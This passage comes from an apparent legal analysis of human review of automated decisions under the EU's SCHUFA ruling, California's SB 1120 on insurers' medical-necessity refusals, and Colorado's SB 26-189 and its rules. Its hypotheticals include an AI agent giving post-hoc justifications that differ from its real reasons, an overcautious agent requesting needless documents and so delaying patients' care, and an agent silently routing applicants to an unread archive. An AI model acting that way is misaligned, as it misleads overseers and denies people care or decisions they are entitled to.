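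The ruling does not settle Bank B's case. The Court gave no percentage, and its own expressions suggest different thresholds. Bank B refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with low scores. One could fairly say that it "draws strongly" on the score, but it is less natural to say that the score has a "determining role" when the other 40 get their loans. German was the language of the case, and German courts ask whether the contract depends *maßgeblich* (roughly, "decisively") on the score, which sounds closer to "determining role", the stricter expression.

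The refusal rates can also mislead about how much the score influenced decisions. Suppose both banks hide the scores and have their officers decide the same applications again. Bank A's officers still refuse 95 of the original 98 people and no one else, because most of these applicants have low incomes and large debts, so seeing the score changed three results. Bank B's officers now refuse only 20 of the original 60 and no one else, so the score accounts for 40 of its refusals. The score had far more influence at Bank B, even though Bank B's officers departed from it more often.

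No particular rate of departure from the score shows that a human is making the decisions. A high rate of agreement is good evidence that the score decides, especially if the bank can't say what else its officers considered, but it isn't proof. A fixed quota of departures would be worse than useless, because officers could meet it by approving every tenth low scorer at random. A bank could measure how much its scores matter by withholding them from a sample of files and comparing the results.

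An individual claim depends on why the bank refused that applicant, not on either rate. If the only reason in an applicant's file at Bank B is "score below limit", she has a good claim, even though the bank lent to 40 others with low scores. An applicant whom Bank A refused for submitting a forged payslip does not have a good claim.

Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, reported another request to the Court of Justice about automated credit scoring, which would let the Court be more precise.

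### An agent that only recommends

If an agent writes "recommend refusal" and the person who receives it almost always refuses, the recommendation is in much the same position as SCHUFA's score.

The ruling applies most directly when the agent belongs to an outside company, such as a screening firm that rates job applicants for employers. That firm may be making decisions about people it never meets, on behalf of employers whose habits it doesn't know. (If it only processes data on an employer's instructions, the GDPR does not treat it as a controller, and the duties under Article 22 stay with the employer.)

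When a bank runs the agent itself, the argument about a gap in protection mostly doesn't apply, because the same company has the software and makes the decision. But the bank is no safer, because the Uber drivers' case showed that a decision still falls under the article when employees' involvement is little more than symbolic. Colorado's law, with its test of "material influence", sets a lower threshold than the SCHUFA ruling.

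An agent can also have more influence than a score does. A loan officer sees a credit score alongside the applicant's payslips and bank statements. An agent may summarise those documents as well, so an officer who doubts its recommendation can check it only against the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out a letter about parental leave, the officer can't take that letter into account. A bank that relies on the officer's judgment to stay outside Article 22 should make sure she sees the original documents.

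The duty to explain is also harder to meet with an agent than with a points table. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the principles actually applied. A language model can later write a fluent justification for recommending a refusal, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. The deployer therefore needs to record the data and criteria the agent used when it made the recommendation, and ideally to test whether different data would have changed the result.

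## California: only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a court has to work out from a bank's behaviour whether a person or a score made the decision. California's legislators tried to avoid that problem by specifying who must decide. Their rule applies to utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment by checking whether it is medically necessary. The insurer may do this before the treatment (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review) or afterwards (retrospective review).

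Insurers already use software for much of this work. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84% said they used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation formerly called the Kaiser Family Foundation.

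SB 1120, also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It added almost identical rules to section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code, for health plans regulated by the Department of Managed Health Care, and to section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code, for insurers regulated by the Department of Insurance.

### What the clinician and the software may each do

California already allowed only physicians and other competent licensed professionals to make these refusals and modifications. SB 1120 added that they must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

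The law is less clear about how specialised the clinician must be. It can be read as requiring competence in the particular field only from professionals who are not physicians. Under that reading, a dermatologist could refuse a request for heart surgery. Illinois has a stricter rule that requires a "clinical peer" to make the refusal.

An insurer may use software in the review if the software works from the same kind of information about the individual patient. The software may not base its output solely on a "group dataset", such as the average hospital stay of people with the same diagnosis. It must not discriminate unlawfully, replace the clinician's decision-making, or harm the patient "directly or indirectly". The last condition is so broad that an insurer could hardly guarantee meeting it.

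Insurers must let regulators inspect the software, disclose in their written procedures how they use and oversee it, and periodically review its results. The Department of Managed Health Care must also check compliance in its regular on-site surveys of health plans. Both regulators can impose a penalty for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. The penalties go into state funds rather than to patients who were wrongly refused care.

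### Software may approve but not refuse

California does not prohibit software from approving care, but it does prohibit software from modifying a request, and a partial approval counts as a modification. If a surgeon requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves 12, the software has made a decision that only a clinician may make.

Software may still refuse payment for reasons unrelated to medical need, such as lapsed coverage. But a reason that looks administrative can depend on a clinical question. For example, a policy may exclude cosmetic surgery, and whether an eyelid operation is cosmetic may depend on how badly the lid obstructs the patient's sight. The ban covers decisions based even "in part" on medical necessity, so the software should not settle that question by itself.

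One sentence in the statute might also prohibit automatic approvals. It reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and deciding that a treatment is necessary is arguably such a determination. The bill's history gives this reading some support. In July 2024 the bill reserved only a "denial, delay, or modification" to clinicians, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). By the end of August the Legislature had adopted the broader wording.

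The narrower reading still seems better. The sentence refers to subdivision (e), which covers only refusals and modifications. Subdivision (d) refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring them to be licensed, and it would be odd to forbid software to do what a clerk may do. The statute also regulates the information on which software "bases its determination", which makes little sense if software may never determine anything. A health plan that wants more certainty can describe its automatic approvals in the written procedures it must file with the Department of Managed Health Care for approval.

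Letting software approve care but not refuse it makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer, and eventually its customers, money. But if software approves all the clear cases, clinicians see only the requests it did not approve. That could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### When handing over a case becomes a delay

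An agent that cannot refuse a request has to pass it to a clinician while the patient waits. The insurer has at most five business days to decide a standard request, or 72 hours (or a shorter federal limit, if one applies) when waiting longer could seriously endanger the patient's health. It has 30 days for a retrospective review. Each period starts when the insurer receives the information it reasonably needs and has requested.

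These are maximum periods, and the insurer must decide sooner if the patient's condition requires it. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If a complete urgent request arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday and the agent puts it in a queue that nobody opens until Monday morning, the clinician has only a few hours left to decide.

The statute accepts three reasons for missing a deadline: the insurer is still waiting for information, it needs to consult an expert reviewer, or it has asked for another examination or test. The insurer must then tell the doctor and the patient in writing what it is waiting for and when it expects to decide. A shortage of clinicians is not an accepted reason. The exception for expert reviewers is limited, and it would excuse understaffing in general if an insurer could call its ordinary medical staff "expert reviewers".

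Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests every working day. Its agent approves 850 and passes 150 to clinicians, who need 15 minutes for each. That takes 37.5 hours a day, or about five full-time clinicians. If the insurer employs three, they can decide 96 cases a day, and the queue grows by 54. Before the end of the second week, new cases wait more than five business days. The three clinicians could keep up only by spending less than ten minutes on each case. Requiring a clinician to decide and setting a deadline are both reasonable, but together they pressure clinicians to sign faster.

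The agent in this example may itself have unlawfully "delayed" care, depending on how that word is read. Elsewhere in the section, a "delay" is a kind of decision, which the insurer must explain to the patient and for which a named professional is responsible. On that reading, the agent may promptly refer a case to a clinician but may not decide to hold it back. Leaving a case in a queue it has identified as overloaded comes close to such a decision. A literal reading would make any referral over doubts about medical necessity an unlawful delay, so software could refer nothing to a human, which would defeat the purpose of the law. The insurer breaks the law by missing the deadline, whether or not the agent unlawfully delayed care.

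An agent can also delay a decision by asking for more documents. The deadline starts to run only once the insurer has the information it needs, so asking for more records can postpone it. The statute therefore lets insurers request only reasonably necessary information. An agent built to avoid mistakes may ask for too much, and nobody may notice because each request looks careful.

If no clinician is available in time, the only decision on medical necessity that the software can lawfully make is to approve the request. An insurer could set the software to approve any request whose deadline is about to pass. Section 1367.01 does not require this, and it does not treat a request as approved when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would protect patients from waiting and give the insurer a strong reason to hire more clinicians, but it would also lead to some unnecessary treatment.

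In 2025 legislators tried to shorten the deadlines for electronic requests to three business days, or 24 hours for urgent ones, through AB 512. The California Medical Association, which had also sponsored SB 1120, argued that the state's response times were among the slowest in the country. According to the California Legislature's *AB 512 Governor's Veto* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that insurers with less time would refuse more requests or decide with incomplete information. He preferred another new law, SB 306, under which regulators are to list services that should not need prior authorization. That would also prevent delays for those services, since nobody would have to request approval.

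### PxDx and nH Predict

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and picked out the claims that did not match its list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and that, because the review took place after treatment, nobody went without care. According to KFF Health News, several news outlets, including ProPublica, have drawn attention to rapid refusals by algorithm, apparently with little human review.

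ProPublica reported that every refusal made through PxDx, Cigna's claim-review system, had a doctor's name on it, so it was not enough for California to require that refusals come from a clinician.

The Assembly committee that considered SB 1120 cited a different system, naviHealth's nH Predict, as background. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, such as the length of a nursing facility stay. UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT later reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected.

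In November 2023, patients with Medicare Advantage plans and the families of others who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians to cut off care. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Its Optum division told Becker's that the tool only helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

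Federal law displaced several of the state-law claims. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions, along with records on the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommend care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court let UnitedHealth keep the source code private. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the software contributed to the increase, but a company that adopts new software to save money may change its instructions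 to staff at the same time.

The court has not yet decided whether the software or the physicians refused the care. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the rule that customers cannot challenge prices filed with a regulator. It also shows that the patients had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected.

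KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. These figures, which are often cited as evidence that such refusals are wrong, do not show how many were, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and they often send documents that the first reviewer did not have. The figures also do not separate refusals that involved software from the rest. Still, with a reversal rate this high, it is hard to believe that nearly all of the refusals nobody appealed were correct.

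### The insurers' objections and enforcement so far

Senator Becker's office announced in *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act* that the bill had no opposition. The next committee's analysis lists three opponents: America's Health Insurance Plans, which represents insurers nationally, and two California trade associations of health plans and insurers. The three groups wanted legislators to remove the requirement that a clinician give final approval to decisions involving AI.

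Insurers have a reasonable case for reviewing requests, since refusing to pay for unnecessary treatment helps keep premiums down. They also have a case for automation. In a survey of California insurers for 2022, the average response to a request for medical care took 100 to 120 hours by phone, post or fax, and 12 to 46 hours electronically. For drugs, however, electronic requests took 31 to 69 hours and were no faster than manual ones. America's Health Insurance Plans says that by 2027 participating insurers will answer at least 80% of prior authorization requests in real time.

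SB 1120 allows most of that, provided that the instant answers are approvals. In 2025 many insurers voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical issues, which makes it harder for them to argue that involving clinicians is unworkable. The stronger objection is that a clinician who doesn't improve on the software's work only adds cost and delay. This supports making sure that the clinician has time to decide, but it could also justify letting software refuse care in fields where it has proved more accurate. California's rule has no exception for those fields.

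Neither California regulator appears to have announced a penalty under the software rules yet. Insurers may be complying, or the regulators may not have found the violations. Neither a patient nor her doctor can tell from a refusal how long the clinician spent on the file. The regulators are better placed to find out because they can inspect the software and its records.

The federal Department of Labor brought a case against a large company that administers claims for employers' health plans, alleging that it automatically refused claims in bulk without considering whether the care in each was medically necessary. The company settled, and a fund now compensates people whose claims it wrongly refused. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the case shows that a regulator can act against bulk refusals without a statute on AI.

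### Medicare and the states that followed California

Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any refusal of care as medically unnecessary. KFF traces these requirements to 2023 regulations and 2024 guidance. "Review" is weaker than California's "made only by", since a person can review a decision that a machine has already drafted. Still, a plan that took the review requirement seriously would do much the same under either rule.

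Medicaid is the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. When a private company manages Medicaid care, the rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make any decision to refuse a service. The rules do not mention software, but the word "individual" probably excludes it, as it does in California's statute.

The federal government is testing more automation in traditional Medicare, where it pays for care directly and has rarely required prior authorization. Under the WISeR pilot, technology companies use AI to help decide prior authorization requests for certain services in six states. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the pilot, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse. But it also said it would pay the companies a share of the savings from care they prevent, so the companies that organise the review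 have a financial reason to want refusals. KFF reports that attempts to get information about the pilot's AI tools have led to litigation.

Other states have adopted similar laws. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. Four states passed such laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). One was Arizona, where a health care provider must independently review a request before an insurer refuses it. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated decision system at any time, and Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI.

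Some of the new laws are weaker than California's. One, quoted in Becker's *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage*, bans only the use of an algorithm as the "sole basis" for refusing, delaying or modifying care. This has the same problem as "solely" in European law, because an insurer could let software supply nearly all the reasons for a refusal as long as an employee contributed something. In California the insurer has to show that a clinician made the decision, and showing that software was only one of several influences is not enough.

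State laws also leave out many people with insurance through work. Federal law generally exempts health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical claims itself, and most workers insured through their jobs are in such plans. Those plans must give claims a "full and fair" review, but the government has not yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. SB 1120 may therefore protect one patient in Los Angeles but not her neighbour, even if the same company handles both their claims.

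The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, although its proposal would keep some general consumer protections. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order cannot itself override such laws. That seems right, so SB 1120 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

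### Signing a machine's draft

Suppose an insurer's AI agent reads a request for back surgery and finds no sign that the patient has tried physiotherapy. The agent drafts a refusal, and a physician signs it.

The physician made the determination if she read the records, considered the surgeon's reasons and was free to approve the operation, no matter who drafted the letter or whether she changed a word of it. Signing without opening the file would not count, because the statute requires her to decide "by reviewing and considering" the patient's history and circumstances. Refusals of the kind ProPublica described at Cigna would fail this test, since nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. California's rule also covers retrospective review, so Cigna's point that it reviewed claims after treatment would not help.

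The outcome is less clear if the physician reads only the agent's summary. An insurer could argue that its physicians have long relied on notes prepared by nurses. But she cannot take into account a document that the summary leaves out, such as a letter from a physiotherapist. She can reasonably rely on a summary for facts that nobody disputes, but she should check the original records on whatever point the refusal depends on, in this case by looking for evidence of physiotherapy.

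The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) does not settle the question. It repeats the requirement that a clinician determine medical necessity, then deals mainly with federal rules against discrimination.

The documents in the nH Predict case give a better idea of what an insurer might have to prove. Training materials, performance reviews and pay can show whether clinicians were free to disagree with the software. A physician might read every page of a file and still not be free to approve the treatment if her manager gives her a lower rating for departing from the software's estimate. Records of which documents she opened, and for how long, would also help, though a long reading time proves little if she never approves treatment that the software recommends refusing.

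California has since adopted a more explicit standard for health care providers. From January 2027, AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their "independent professional judgment" when AI output informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law does not apply to insurers' coverage decisions, but a regulator or court deciding whether an insurer's physician really made a determination could sensibly ask whether she exercised that kind of judgment.

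## Colorado: human review after an adverse outcome

Colorado's first AI law never took effect. The legislature passed SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, in 2024 and later moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026).

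Both Colorado laws let software turn someone down for a job or a flat by itself, and the person can then ask for human review. California's rule on medical necessity, by contrast, reserves the decision for a human.

The 2024 law would have let people appeal against an adverse decision unless an appeal was against their interest, for example because the delay would endanger their life. The appeal would have included human review "if technically feasible". SB 26-189 offers "meaningful human review" and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new condition gives businesses more room to refuse, because a person can nearly always read a file, but that may cost more than the business thinks the case is worth. However, SB 26-189 defines human review in some detail, while the 2024 law did not define it, so a glance at the screen might have been enough.

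The replacement also dropped the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Those duties would have made deployers look for faults in a system before anyone complained. Without them, finding faults depends more on people asking for a review, which few people do.

### Which software the law covers

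The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention AI, so it includes many programs that employers used long before the recent AI boom, as the employment law firm Littler points out. The law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's privacy rules exempt smaller businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

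The law excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and similar tools. More importantly, it excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

Suppose a letting company receives 200 applications for a flat, and its AI agent puts each applicant's documents in a separate folder. That is organising, so the exclusion applies. If the agent also labels each applicant "strong" or "weak", it is classifying people and the exclusion no longer applies. A harder case is an agent that sends 40 folders to the manager and 160 to an archive that nobody opens. The agent has in effect refused 160 people, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it that way even if the company called it routing.

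The law is weaker on summaries. If an agent only summarises, the exclusion seems to protect the company even when the summary leaves out the document that mattered.

The definition also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody configures or intends them for these decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. The exclusion would probably not cover a recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks which five people to interview, because she intends to use the answer in hiring.

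### Which decisions it covers

A consequential decision concerns someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. A decision about price or other terms also counts if the terms are bad enough to effectively shut the person out. A separate law, HB 26-1139, deals with AI in health-insurance coverage decisions and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

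The exceptions include advertising, content moderation, routine scheduling and fraud prevention. Littler adds that the law does not protect independent contractors. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam would therefore probably have had no claim in Colorado if the company treated them as contractors. Even if it had treated them as employees, the exception for fraud prevention might have defeated their claim.

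A person has a right to human review only after an "adverse outcome". This means a refusal, the loss or material reduction of an opportunity or service, or materially worse terms than similar people receive.

### Material influence

The law applies only if the software materially influenced the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, recommending one of them or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

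Colorado's material influence threshold is lower than the one in the SCHUFA case, where the score had a "determining role" in the bank's decision. A score can meet Colorado's threshold even if the loan officer also weighed the applicant's income and savings. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) complained that the threshold is also much lower than in California's privacy rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

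A low threshold makes sense for a law with fairly mild duties. Colorado requires the deployer to tell people about the software and to reconsider the decision if they ask, but it does not forbid the decision, as Article 22 may.

### Notice, disclosure and correction

A deployer must give clear notice before using covered software. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the "apply" button, is enough.

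If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to find out more, including the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used. Lenders can add this information to the notice they already send refused applicants under federal law.

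Samayoa (2026), in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it*, criticizes the new law because describing the software's role does not necessarily explain the result. For example, "An automated score formed part of our assessment" could be accurate and still leave a refused tenant with no idea what to challenge.

The Colorado Attorney General's office tried to close this gap in its first draft of the rules under the Act, published in August 2026 as *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The draft required deployers to give specific principal reasons, such as a credit score or length of employment, rather than "internal standards." If a credit score of 580 led to automatic refusal, the deployer would have to say so. It would also have to disclose any risk score or inference behind the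 outcome. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, argued that several of these requirements exceeded the Attorney General's authority.

People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Suppose a landlord's software gives a woman a risk score of 82 out of 100, partly because her file wrongly records an eviction. She can have the eviction removed, and under the August draft the landlord would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected data. If she objects to the score only because she thinks she is a careful tenant, she cannot have it corrected and needs a person to review the decision.

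### What counts as meaningful human review

The Senate amended the bill on 6 May, six days before it passed. Under that version, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output.

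This comes close to what European regulators expect of a person who intervenes under Article 22. The most obvious omission is enough time for the review, since a trained reviewer with full authority and the file open can still do very little in 90 seconds.

A business can also refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable. The employment law firm Ogletree asks whether an employer that rejected hundreds or thousands of applicants would have to reconsider them all, and whether the answer changes if a CV-sorting tool screened out only fifteen.

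The August draft's factors for deciding whether a review was reasonable included the harm to the person, whether that harm was reversible, the cost of the review, the size of the business and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. The deployer could rebut this only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

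Ogletree's question is less alarming given that an employer only has to review the cases of people who ask. If an employer rejects 2,000 people and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing everyone would take 1,000 hours. If only 2% ask, the employer would have 40 reviews to do, which would take 20 hours. The share could be higher where asking takes one click, so an employer would be wise to count its requests for a few months before claiming that it cannot cope with them.

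One of the draft's examples shows how much the kind of review matters. A property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software has counted violations of the rental agreement. The tenant has evidence that the company investigated some of these violations and found him not at fault. Checking the software would not help, because it never had that information, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence herself.

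In the other example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. She never looks at the evidence behind the score, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. If the score is low for a bad reason, this review won't reveal it.

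### The presumption in the adopted rules

The Attorney General adopted the rules, 4 CCR 904-6, on 19 November 2026. They were not yet final as of 3 December, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters that quotes the adopted text.

Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. A recruiter who has seen an applicant's match score is therefore using covered software unless the employer can show otherwise.

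The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- had the subject-matter expertise to do it.

Evidence that the decision was inconsistent with the output also helps.

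Under the rules, the presumption applies even to a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews every candidate, if he also looks at each candidate's AI score while deciding. He can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If he instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, he has no evidence to rebut it with.

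In practice, then, the manager needs notes. He could write down his assessment of each candidate before opening the scores, which takes almost no effort and is hard to fake afterwards. An earlier version of the rules gave this as an example of rebuttal evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns employers that saying a human made the final decision is not a rebuttal by itself.

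The presumption changed during drafting. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the August draft, it applied only if the output was also consistent with the final decision. The October draft kept that condition, but the wording Staney quotes omits it and lists disagreement with the software among the evidence for rebuttal. So the presumption seems broader now, and an employer that departed from the software's advice has to raise that in rebuttal. The requirement of enough time is also new since August.

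### How small a factor is trivial

In August the Department also asked the public to choose between two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, a factor was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so a factor could be nontrivial even if others mattered more. Under the second, a factor was trivial if it was not "substantial", which could be because other information played a significantly larger role. The October draft used the second definition, and the rebuttal evidence in the adopted rules closely resembles the list that accompanied that definition.

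The choice can matter when candidates are close. Suppose an employer scores two finalists out of 100, with up to 90 points for interviews and work samples and up to 10 from AI software. Ana gets 74 from the interviewers and 5 from the software, for a total of 79. Ben gets 72 and 9, for a total of 81, so the employer hires him.

The software supplied a tenth of the marks and decided the result. Under the first definition, its score was clearly more than trivial. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interviews and work samples played a far larger role. Ana would have a decent reply, because the August version of that test also considered whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and the interviews and work samples favoured her. But she would need to know the marks to make this argument. The first definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis",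 and she would not need this argument under it.

### Deadlines, reviewers and the bar on AI

Staney lists the four deadlines set by the adopted rules. The deployer has 30 days after the decision to send the disclosure, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days. The August draft had the same deadlines, except that the deployer had to provide more information immediately through a link or telephone line, or within ten business days by post or email.

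These periods run one after the other. An employer that rejects an applicant on 1 March can wait until 31 March to send the disclosure. If she asks for a review the same day, the employer has until 15 May. By then, someone else has probably been doing the job for weeks. The August draft would have required deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That would have helped a tenant facing the end of a lease much more than a rejected job applicant, since an employer can hardly keep every post open. SIFMA argued that the Attorney General had no authority to require a suspension.

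The August draft went further than the statute on the choice of reviewer. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor reported to the person who did. Senior managers could not influence the reviewer's decision, and the deployer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer had to give reasons specific to the evidence, and the deployer had to record what the reviewer had available and when the review took place. These precautions are sensible because an employee who reviews her manager's decision knows what answer he would prefer. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the October draft was still more prescriptive than the statute.

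AI "may not assist" in the review, so an employer cannot have a second AI agent assess the first one's decision and ask an employee to sign the result. The reviewer may presumably still examine the original software, since under the August draft she was sometimes expected to correct it and run the decision again. She would then be reviewing the software rather than relying on its advice.

It is less clear whether an agent may summarise the file for the reviewer. In the August draft, the ban applied to "ADMT", which the law defines to exclude tools that only summarise. Read literally, the draft would allow a summary. A cautious deployer would still give her the original documents. An agent could safely log the request, confirm its receipt and deliver the complete file.

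### Objections from businesses and consumer groups

Crenshaw argued that the presumption "penalizes accuracy". Under the October draft, a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds triggered the presumption by agreeing with it. He also thought the presumption removed the incentive to have a human review cases, and asked the Department to use the rebuttal factors as the test instead.

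He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption, like the Bayreuth court's in Germany, only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer is in a much better position to do so than a rejected applicant, who did not see how the decision was made. An employer that cannot rebut the presumption has to send a disclosure and handle a request for review, but this does not mean it has discriminated against anyone. Employers still have a reason to involve people properly, since the law does not apply to a well-documented human decision.

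The objection about timing is stronger. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have as little as two months to build compliance programmes once the requirements were settled, and that human review is complicated to set up. Businesses ended up with 43 days. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months or staged deadlines, and SIFMA had asked for no enforcement before 2028. Technology, banking and other business groups raised the short timetable again at the public hearing on 26 October (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

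Businesses have known the main duties since May, but they could not sensibly train reviewers or design their records while the test for material influence was still changing. The Department replied by promising to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw, who quotes the promise, says it does not bind anyone later.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposed in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people should receive reasons specific to their own decision and that deployers should record what the reviewer considered. Both measures would make it harder to pass off a quick confirmation as a review.

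### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the case some weeks later, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Meanwhile, a working group convened by Governor Polis drafted the slimmer law that replaced the 2024 one. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) attributes the change partly to sustained local and national pressure, political and legal.

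The federal pressure had started earlier, with President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which created the task force to challenge state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law, saying that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the administration considers burdensome.

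That argument is weaker against SB 26-189, which drops the 2024 law's duty of care to prevent such discrimination. A right to have a person review a refusal does not require a model to produce any particular result. A company could still object to the disclosures the law requires, and Congress could still override the whole law.

A court order in the xAI case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported the suspension in October, and according to Staney it was still in effect on 3 December. Both treat the order as covering the new law, but that could be disputed because xAI sued over provisions that the legislature has since repealed and rewritten.

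The order stops the Attorney General from enforcing the law but does not change its start date. Only he can enforce it, and he must normally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, so a deployer that is late with a disclosure may be able to correct it in time. Missing records, which a deployer must keep for three years, are harder to correct. If the court rules for the state in the spring, an employer can still write a missing letter, but it cannot reconstruct how long a hiring manager spent on a candidate's work samples in January.

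## Britain and California's privacy rules: how much human involvement is enough

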